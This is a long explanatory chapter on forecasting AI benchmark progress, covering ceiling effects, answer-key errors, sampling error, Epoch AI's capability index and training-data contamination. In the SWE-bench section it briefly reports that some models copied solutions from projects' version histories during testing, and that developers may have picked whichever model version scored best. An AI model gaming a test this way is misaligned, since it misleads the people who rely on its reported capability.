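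The tournament also tested whether accuracy on short-term questions indicates whose long-term forecasts to trust. The organizers found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. So far, short-term benchmark questions haven't helped to settle disagreements about long-term risk.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasts for 2025 were considerably closer. At the start of the year, the website AI Digest collected predictions from 421 people, most of them early in their careers and expecting rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results for five benchmarks:

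| Benchmark | Record when the survey opened | Median forecast | Record at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

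These records rose sharply in one year, so a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate. The forecasters underestimated the Cybench score partly because some expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. Extrapolating past scores would not have corrected this mistake about the companies' behaviour.

The forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, so they were about as uncertain as they should have been. They did clearly better than the forecasters in the earlier Metaculus tournament, although those forecasters often had to predict further ahead.

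The median FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly by luck. OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for its o3 model while the survey was open. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median of those made after it was about 10% above. The starting and final scores are also not strictly comparable, because the first came from OpenAI's own test and the second from Epoch AI's, which often gives lower scores. OSWorld's figures are not strictly comparable either, because its developers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

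The same people did worse on questions other than benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Forecasters in the Metaculus tournament had underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated economic measures, so forecasters don't always err in the same direction.

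Some forecasts for 2025 were too high. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Forecasters were further off on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI on the full* (2025) asked for the best score before 2026. An early median from 14 forecasters was 64.6%, and the estimate was 55.4% with 24 forecasters and 49.6% with 60.

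Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best score at the end of the year, about 37%, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts and their outcomes. This was below even the last of these medians and just below the middle half of that forecast, which ran from 37.8% to 61.6%. Other sources may give different figures, because the score depends on who runs the test and whether the model can use tools.

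### Forecasts for 2026

In 2026 progress was again faster than some well-informed forecasters expected. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) concerns Humanity's Last Exam, where the highest score in early February was 38.3%. Soon after the question opened, forecasters saw a 79% chance of a score between 50% and 65%, a 21% chance of one between 65% and 75%, and no chance of anything higher. In November Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The question will be resolved using the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, where the score may be lower.

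Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions that its author made in January. In each of five areas, the author gave AI an 80% chance of completing an easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of completing a harder one. By August, AI had solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad and finished two Pokémon games, but it was still far from organizing a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, the author judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted.

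The author's forecast of how long a software task AI could complete had already proved too low by early March. That forecast could be checked against a number, but some of the others were hard to judge. One concerned whether AI could write a paper fit for a leading mathematics or computer science journal. AI had proved more than a dozen open results by August, but several people told the author that it could not yet explain them well enough for such a paper. The author considered the prediction "beaten in spirit".

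## What happens when scores approach the ceiling

At the end of 2025, the best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, was about 41%. By mid-September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement had reported that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest problems, and had described the benchmark as saturated. A better model can raise the Tier 4 score by at most two points.

Top scores usually stop separating systems some way below 100, because answer keys contain mistakes and tests have a limited number of questions.

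### Mistakes in the answer key

Suppose a yes-or-no test has the wrong answer in its key for 5% of the questions. A system that knows every answer will score 95. To score higher, it has to repeat some of the key's mistakes, either by luck or because its training data contained the same ones. If a system answers correctly with probability a, and a share e of the key is wrong, its expected score is

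a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

With e at 5%, this gives:

| True accuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 80% | 77% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 98% | 93.2% |
| 100% | 95% |

If 5% of the labels on a two-choice test are wrong, a system whose true accuracy improves from 90% to 98% makes a fifth as many mistakes as before, but its measured error rate only falls by about half, from 14% to 6.8%. Someone who takes 100 as the ceiling will think the system can still gain 6.8 points, but the ceiling is 95, so it can gain only 1.8. A forecasting question with a threshold of 96 might never resolve, however good AI becomes.

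The answer key for SuperGLUE's MultiRC task and the labels in COCO contain mistakes. Software tests can also be wrong. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) recounts an OpenAI finding about SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real programs. Many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions. For most benchmarks nobody knows the error rate, because finding it would mean paying experts to redo the answer key.

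### Too few questions

DeBERTa, the first system to pass SuperGLUE's human baseline, got 140 of the 146 pronoun questions in the WSC task right, or 95.9%. The standard error estimates how much that score would vary with a different set of questions:

√(s(1 − s)/n) = √(0.959 × 0.041/146) = 0.016, or 1.6 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so here it runs from 92.7% to 99.1%. This simple formula is unreliable near 100%. Wilson's method, which works better there, gives 91.3% to 98.1%.

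When two systems answer the same questions, a more precise comparison uses only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. Suppose a newer system gets all of DeBERTa's 140 right, plus five of the six that DeBERTa missed. If the two systems were equally good, each of those five questions would be like a coin toss, and the chance that all five would favour the same system is 1 in 16. Researchers usually want a chance below 1 in 20 before they call a difference real. With all six, the chance is 1 in 32, so only a perfect score on WSC would be good evidence that a system is better than DeBERTa at this task. But if the answer key contained a single mistake, a system that understood every sentence would not get a perfect score.

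Sampling error does shrink as scores rise, but the gaps between systems shrink faster. The table shows what happens on a test of 300 questions if each new system makes half as many mistakes as the last. The margin is how large a gap has to be before it is unlikely to be chance, if each system answers its own random set of questions:

| Scores compared | Gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 95% | 5 points | 4.2 points |
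| 95% and 97.5% | 2.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 97.5% and 98.75% | 1.25 points | 2.2 points |

Each step is the same relative improvement, but the test can detect only the first. Distinguishing 94.5% from 95.5% in this way would take about 3,650 questions. Fewer are enough if both systems answer the same questions, since they tend to make some of the same mistakes.

### How common saturation is

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from Papers with Code. About half had results from fewer than three different dates, too few to show any trend. For 654 benchmarks with at least five successive records over at least a year, a neural network sorted the score curves by shape. There were 1,079 curves, because some benchmarks have several measures:

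| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

A curve that levels off may have reached its ceiling, but Ott and colleagues note that methods may also have stopped improving, or researchers may have lost interest. A forecaster can't tell which from the curve's shape alone. The 241 late rises show that a flat curve may not have reached its ceiling. The study may also have missed some of the fastest cases, since a benchmark that got close to its ceiling in two or three jumps would not have had five records.

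Akhtar and colleagues looked for saturation directly, on 60 text benchmarks. They drew many of these from the reports that large AI developers publish with their models. For each benchmark they took the five best scores and calculated

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²).

The index is close to 1 when the five models are practically tied. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 upwards, which means the best and fifth-best models are less than 0.6 standard errors apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, and 14 of those had an index above 0.9. The highly saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five years, a difference that could be due to chance.

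The figure of 29 depends heavily on the researchers' decision to replace each test's number of questions with its square root, which they did to keep a few enormous tests from dominating the results. A test with 10,000 questions therefore counted as having 100. Suppose the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 88%. With 10,000 questions, the gap is 4.5 standard errors and the index is practically zero. With 100, the gap is 0.45 standard errors and the index is about 0.8, so the same test counts as highly saturated. The researchers sorted the benchmarks into five saturation bands, and only 18% stayed in the same band when they used the real sizes. The order of the benchmarks changed little, so the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

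The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. Five models that all scored about 10% would count as saturating a test, although they had failed most of it. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation in practice.

Tests with more questions were less saturated, as expected from the arithmetic. Tests written by experts also seemed to last longer than others of a similar age. Keeping the questions secret can stop a model from memorizing the answers, but it doesn't make the questions harder. It made no clear difference to saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions.

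Another remedy is to keep replacing the questions. Akhtar and colleagues cite Dynabench, a 2021 project that continually collected new test items, including ones that existing models were meant to get wrong. This keeps a test difficult, but a record score of 80% on this year's questions may be a bigger achievement than 85% on last year's.

### When a high score is good news

If a test measures a skill well, saturation may just mean that models have learned the skill. Stricter scoring can help check this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four similar ones.

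The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts. When they had to get every attempt in a group right, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Occasional, unrelated mistakes would account for most of this drop, since four independent attempts would all succeed 85% of the time at 96% accuracy and 92% of the time at 98%. The stricter score spreads the five models over 12 points instead of 2, but sampling error also grows because there are only 136 groups, so the test's ability to separate the models improves by much less than the spread does.

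For some purposes, the stricter score is also more relevant. Someone who uses a model for the same simple job every day cares more about whether it ever fails than whether it usually succeeds.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The more common response to saturation is to write a harder test, as SuperGLUE's creators did when GLUE became too easy for models. After models passed 90% on MMLU, a 57-subject test, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI made Humanity's Last Exam. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) says the test is meant to be the last broad academic test of its kind with questions that have definite answers.

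Humanity's Last Exam began with 3,000 questions and now has 2,500. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions wrote them, competing for $500,000 in prizes, and a quick internet search could not be enough to answer them. In early 2025, the best model in the original paper scored 8%, and Scale AI reported that the models of the time got fewer than 10% right. The record was already around 37% when *Nature* published the benchmark in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The record reached 74.2% in November 2026, with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

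Part of that rise comes from different test conditions. Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools such as web search. *Humanity’s Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, lists an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. If tools helped Fable 5.2 by the same eight points, it would score about 66% without them. Refusals can also lower scores. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in an independent test despite refusing 9% of the questions. If every refusal counted as a wrong answer, it got 58% of the others right.

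Whether ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, is saturated depends on the software used to run the model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the test's organizers use for every company's models, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

A forecaster could extend the scores on Humanity's Last Exam with the same S-curve that failed on SuperGLUE. The record rose from 8% to 74.2% in 21 and a half months, or 0.16 a month in log-odds. At that rate, it would reach 90% in June 2027. Using the estimated 66% without tools gives a slower rise and a date around September. Both dates assume a ceiling of 100%, so they are too early if the answer key has many mistakes.

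The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 68% on it in October 2026. Better questions should raise the real ceiling, but the smaller number of questions increases the sampling error. The 95% margin is ±1.7 points for a score of 74.2% on 2,500 questions and ±2.9 points for 68% on 1,000 questions. HLE-Diamond also starts a new series of scores, so forecasts about the original exam still depend on someone continuing to run it.

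### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The research group Epoch AI tries to get around saturation by combining benchmarks. According to its *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index applies the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to scores from 41 benchmarks. The method is item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score is

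1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises as capability increases. The method estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from the published scores.

As a simplified example, take an old test with a difficulty of 120 and a new one with a difficulty of 150, both with a slope of 0.1:

| Model's capability | Old test | New test |
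|---|---|---|
| 140 | 88% | 27% |
| 150 | 95% | 50% |
| 160 | 98% | 73% |

Suppose only the first model took both tests. Its log-odds are 2 on the old test and −1 on the new one, a difference of 3. Dividing by the slope shows that the new test is 30 points harder. The second model took only the new test and scored 50%, so its capability is 150, ten points above the first model's. The third model is another ten points better. That improvement adds 23 percentage points on the new test but would add only three on the old one.

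Linking an old test to a new one works only if some models get middling scores on both. If a model scores 99.9% on the old test, it is hard to tell how far its ability exceeds the test's difficulty. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for guessing.

Slopes also help explain why some benchmarks last longer than others. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. For a model's expected score to go from 20% to 80%, its capability has to rise by about 35 points for WeirdML but only 13 for ARC-AGI. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, that would take two and a half years for WeirdML and 11 months for ARC-AGI.

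*A benchmark is a sensor* points out that test designers face a trade-off. A test whose questions are all about equally hard separates models well near that level and badly elsewhere. A mixture of easy and hard questions works over a wider range, but it has fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier. The formula predicts that two models at 169 and 174 would score 87% and 91% on WeirdML, and 99.3% and 99.8% on ARC-AGI.

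### The trend in the index

Unlike a percentage, the index has no maximum, so a straight trend line doesn't reach a ceiling. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that the method doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force scores to rise steadily over time.

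Epoch AI also forecast from the trend line that a record-setting model released on 12 November 2026 would score 168, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 came out three days earlier, and Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for it in its 11 November newsletter, just below the top of the range. Taken at face value, that score is about five months ahead of the trend.

Some of the lead may come from changes in the index. Each new set of results alters the estimates for existing models as well, and several have gone up:

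| Model | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | 162.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 152 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 169 |

The first figure for Fable 5 comes from a June report by ProPakistani, the later one for Opus 4.5 from Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, and the later one for Astra from the November newsletter. If a similar boost added three points to Fable 5.2's score, removing it would halve the model's lead over the trend, so a forecaster should be slow to conclude that progress has sped up again.

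A forecasting question about the index needs to name the date on which the score will be read, because a score can rise without any change to the model. Astra gained three points this way, equal to about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace. With a threshold of 168, a question could have resolved no in one month and yes in another for the same model.

Combining tests removes the ceiling, but the index still can't always show which model is ahead. In June, Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro's record by one point, and ProPakistani reported that this was the first time in over a year that an Anthropic model had led. In the September data, the gap was 0.8 points, while each model's 90% interval was about six points wide.

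### What the index can't fix

The units have no direct meaning. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to give convenient numbers, according to its *FAQ*, so a point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. A gain of 14 points multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 3 on WeirdML and by 19 on ARC-AGI. The scale doesn't measure how much useful work a model can do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

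Faults in the benchmarks also distort the index. Its formula assumes that a good enough model can score 100%. If 5% of the answers in a benchmark's answer key are wrong and its slope is 0.1, a model that knows everything will appear to be only 29 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and a better model will look the same. The missing points can even lower the model's estimated ability too far, because the method assumes that scores vary less near 100%. If scores typically vary by 10 points in the middle of the range, the method assumes they vary by only about 2 at an expected score of 99%, so a score of 95% caused by errors in the key would look like fairly strong evidence of lower ability. Other benchmarks in the index will partly correct this, unless their keys have similar errors.

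*Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers test AI, reports that the index uses each model's best result on a benchmark across different settings, such as reasoning time. A model tested in many settings therefore has more chances of a high score than one tested once. The best result is also closer to the model's peak performance than to what most users get.

Finally, a single number hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall score of 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scores 170 on mathematics, a record at the time. On software engineering it scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167, so a company choosing between them for programming by overall score would have picked the weaker model.

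## When test material is in the training data

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark used in the forecasts for 2025. One of the two reasons it gave in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) was contamination, meaning that leading models had learned some of the answers in training. Language models train on much of the public web, where people post benchmarks, their solutions and the articles the questions are based on.

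Contamination raises a score only if the model does better on the questions it has seen. Suppose a model has seen a share c of the test questions, and gets a share b of those right and a share a of the others. Its score is

(1 − c)a + cb,

so contamination has added c(b − a). Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, measured this for a model trained on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Of 50,000 ImageNet photographs used to test the model, 4.6% had a nearly identical copy in LAION. The model named 67.7% of these correctly, compared with 53.5% of the others. That is a large advantage, but it added only 0.6 points to the overall score because there were so few copies.

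### How test material gets in

Test material in the training data does the most damage when a question appears with its answer, because the model can then memorize the answer. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this can happen, such as training on the benchmark's own files, a blog post that works through the solutions, or question-and-answer collections made for fine-tuning. The material may also be paraphrased or translated, which makes it harder to find.

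A test question in the training data does less harm if its answer is not there too. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) searched C4, the web text on which Google trained T5, for exact copies of test items. They found 2.4% of the BoolQ items and, for RTE, whose items are pairs of texts, 6.0% of the first texts and 10.8% of the second. They found no case where someone had put a test set online and its answers had ended up in C4. Even if T5 got all the matching BoolQ items right and 90% of the rest, the matches would have added only 0.24 points to its BoolQ score and 0.03 to its SuperGLUE average.

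Some SuperGLUE tasks, such as COPA (2011) and WSC (2012), are older than the benchmark and have had more time to spread. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) searched four large collections of training text for 82 test sets. RedPajama contained every COPA item, and The Pile contained some of WSC and WiC, but 67 of the test sets did not turn up in any of the collections. The search looked for the questions and did not check for the answers, so it gives an upper limit on exact copies that could help a model.

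Finally, the training data may include the test's source documents. BoolQ's paragraphs, for example, come from Wikipedia, which most language models are trained on. This gives the model background knowledge, but not the answer to a particular question.

COCO's Flickr photographs can also end up in web-scale image collections. Ramos and colleagues found identical or nearly identical copies of 4.59% of COCO's test pictures in LAION-400M. If the 427 million pictures used to train InternImage, a former record holder, overlap with COCO at the same rate, they include copies of about 900 of the 20,000 test pictures, though without COCO's boxes. Within COCO itself, about 3% of the 2017 validation pictures have a near-duplicate elsewhere in the collection. If that near-duplicate is in the training set, the detector has been trained on its boxes too. Ramos and colleagues did not measure how either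 kind of overlap affects AP.

Atari57 has no separate test set, so agents train on the same games they are tested on. The closest equivalent to contamination is memorizing a sequence of moves, which is much harder with sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random. Ordinary contamination could matter when a general-purpose language model plays Atari, because its training data may include guides to the games.

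### Searching the training data

The most common way to detect contamination is to look for sequences of words that appear in both the test and the training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-3. OpenAI ignored capitalization and punctuation, and flagged a test item if any 13-word sequence in it also appeared in the training data. For tests with short items, it used shorter sequences, such as nine words for COPA. It then compared the model's score on the unflagged items with its score on the full test.

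OpenAI had meant to remove the overlapping text before training, but a bug left some of it in, and training the model again would have cost too much. These are the results for SuperGLUE's development sets:

| Task | Items flagged | Score on all items | Score on unflagged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD | 61% | 89.5 | 88.2 |
| BoolQ | 60% | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| MultiRC | 59% | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| WSC | 40% | 76.9 | 79.0 |
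| WiC | 8% | 51.4 | 51.3 |
| RTE | 8% | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| CB | 7% | 80.4 | 78.8 |
| COPA | 3% | 93.0 | 92.8 |

GPT-3's average over the eight SuperGLUE tasks is 76.61 for all items and 76.65 for the unflagged ones, so contamination does not seem to have helped it. Many of the flags were probably harmless. On three other reading tests, the method flagged more than 90% of the items, but in every case that Brown and colleagues inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the question or answer.

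The comparison can mislead if the flagged items are easier or harder than the rest. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the unflagged items. A model 25 times smaller, which could memorize much less, had a similar drop. Brown and colleagues therefore suspected that the flagged items were easier but could not prove it.

Searching for matching words also misses paraphrases, and it often flags stock phrases that reveal nothing about the test. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) tried four versions of the method with seven models on 13 benchmarks. The best version counted only the longest match in each item, so that short matches from many unrelated documents didn't add up. It found significant gains from contamination on ten benchmarks, compared with seven for each of the others.

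For the biggest model, from Meta's first Llama series, the estimated gains were 18 points on the programming test HumanEval and 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. But Singh and colleagues found no significant effect on COPA, even though the method flagged up to about half of the items. They chose the method and cut-off that showed the clearest effect on each benchmark, so their estimates may be somewhat too high.

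Meta used a similar method for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta flagged 52% of Natural Questions, a set of questions people had asked Google, but found virtually no effect on the score. On BIG-Bench Hard, it flagged 95% of the items and estimated gains of 26 to 41 points, depending on the model. Those estimates rely on the remaining 5% of items, which may not be typical of the test.

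### Asking the model what it remembers

Companies now keep most of their training data secret, so outsiders usually have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. In a completion test, they give the model the beginning of a test item and see whether it can produce the rest word for word. They can also hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. Someone who knows the subject can work out the right answer, but would rarely guess the exact wording of a wrong one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes research which found that some commercial models could supply the hidden wrong option.

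Another test uses the order of the questions. A model that wasn't trained on the benchmark's file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than a random one. If a tester compares the published order with 99 random ones, such a model has only a 1% chance of giving the published order the highest probability. But the test works only if the training data contained many of the questions together in that order.

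A model may have learned from test questions it cannot recite, since it can still remember the answers. Later training can also hide signs of contamination. And a model that can recite a question might have answered it correctly without having seen it. A review of 55 studies, which *Why machines will still not rule the world* also cites, concluded that no existing detection method is reliable for every type of contamination and model.

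### Old questions and new ones: GSM1k

The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems. Their new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people without AI help.

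A lower score on new problems is evidence of contamination only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. They were therefore written to match the old ones in number of steps and size of answer. When workers who had not written them saw four old problems and a new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new ones may even have been slightly easier.

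Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, and models from the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. With 1,205 problems, the margin of sampling error is about 2.3 points either way at a score of 80%, so a drop of a point or two in one model is weak evidence of contamination, much weaker than a consistent drop across a whole family.

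Even the worst affected models had learned some mathematics. Phi-2 dropped 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Contamination was probably not the only cause of the drops. Models that assigned higher probability to the old test questions tended to drop more, but the correlation was only 0.36. One model dropped a lot without assigning the questions an especially high probability. The Llemma models had a few GSM8k problems in their training data and hardly dropped at all. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on very similar problems, or kept whichever version of a model did best on the benchmark.

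### Adding the test on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect most clearly by deliberately putting test questions into the training data. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) added questions from seven benchmarks, including BoolQ. Their largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters, correctly answered 52% of unseen questions, compared with 68% of questions that had appeared four times in training, 82% of those that had appeared 12 times, and 95% of those that had appeared 144 times.

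But the models also forgot the questions as training continued. When Bordt and colleagues trained a smaller model on far more new text after it had seen the questions, the advantage disappeared, even for questions it had seen 144 times. In a similar experiment, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that a small effect remained at 144 repetitions. Bordt and colleagues also inserted the questions four times partway through the training of a larger model, OLMo-7B, which raised its accuracy by 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, that gain had shrunk by 87%, to about 2 points. Developers often train models on much more text than was used in the experiments that found large effects, so a few copies of a test may make little difference to the final score.

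The effect of contamination also depends on the type of answer. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The models had to write out a solution instead of choosing an option. Up to ten copies had little effect on the number of correct answers, but at about 100 copies the score jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to almost zero, because the models had memorized the solutions without learning to solve the problems.

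However, changing the wording does not always remove the advantage. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 four-option programming tasks, each with a secret fact that determined the correct option. Singh trained two copies of each model, giving each copy the facts for a different half of the tasks, so that only one copy had the fact for any given task. Having the facts raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points on the original tasks and by 3.2 to 10.3 points on reworded ones.

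The two results probably differ because Singh's models were larger and had to remember only one fact per task, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues' small models had to reproduce a whole solution. A good score on reworded questions therefore can't rule out contamination.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. The descriptions and the programmers' original fixes are public, so they can easily end up in training data.

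OpenAI researchers became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that they considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from a later version of the software.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the answers and tried different ways of getting the models to reproduce memorized material, while another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

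This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how much this raised their scores. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark. If GPT-5.2 solved them all only because it had seen the answers, contamination added about 6 points, as much as the record had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). The true figure could be lower, since a model can sometimes guess what a badly written task requires. OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was its faulty tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

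OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation because about 30% of the tasks were faulty. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. Removing the solutions from the training data would not have prevented this, because the models found them during the test.

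### Keeping questions secret or replacing them

Organizers can keep the test answers private, as they did for SuperGLUE and for WinoGrande, a much larger test in the style of WSC. Elazar and colleagues found none of WinoGrande in the training text they searched. But the questions are still public, and anyone who works out the answers can post them.

Zhang and colleagues kept the GSM1k questions private as well. Outsiders can't check a private test for mistakes, and its owners have to send the questions to a company's servers to test a model that runs only there. Zhang and colleagues thought companies usually did not train on such questions, but held back a few problems in case they needed to check. They promised to publish the test by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%.

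Another option is to keep adding new questions. LiveCodeBench continually collects recent programming problems, so testers can limit a test to those published after a model's training data ends. This requires constant work, including retesting older models on the new questions. Having a program change the numbers in existing problems takes less work, but it covers only a small part of the subject.

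*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that people quickly copy new test questions into forums and other datasets, and that even tests with restricted access can leak indirectly. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, though it acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

### Early thresholds and false trends

Contamination can make a record reach a threshold early. Suppose a model would get 75% of unseen questions right, but has seen 20% of the test questions and gets all of those right. Its score is 0.8 × 75 + 20 = 80%. At the pace of recent progress on Humanity's Last Exam, going from 75% to 80% takes just under two months, so the record would reach an 80% threshold about two months early.

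The effect on a trend depends on whether contamination is growing. If the share of test questions the model has seen rises from zero to 20% in a year while its real accuracy stays at 75%, the score rises by five points without any progress. If the share stays at 20%, every score is too high, but the trend is too flat, because a real gain of ten points adds only eight to the score. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* cites research from 2024 which found that contamination had increased over time, so past trends are more likely to be too steep than too flat.

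Forecasts based on training compute have a similar problem. Schaeffer and colleagues used models that had not been trained on the MATH test to estimate E, the part of the test loss that no amount of compute can remove. Almost all of their models trained on at least one copy of the test had a loss below E. A forecaster who fitted one curve to both kinds of model would misjudge what more compute can do.

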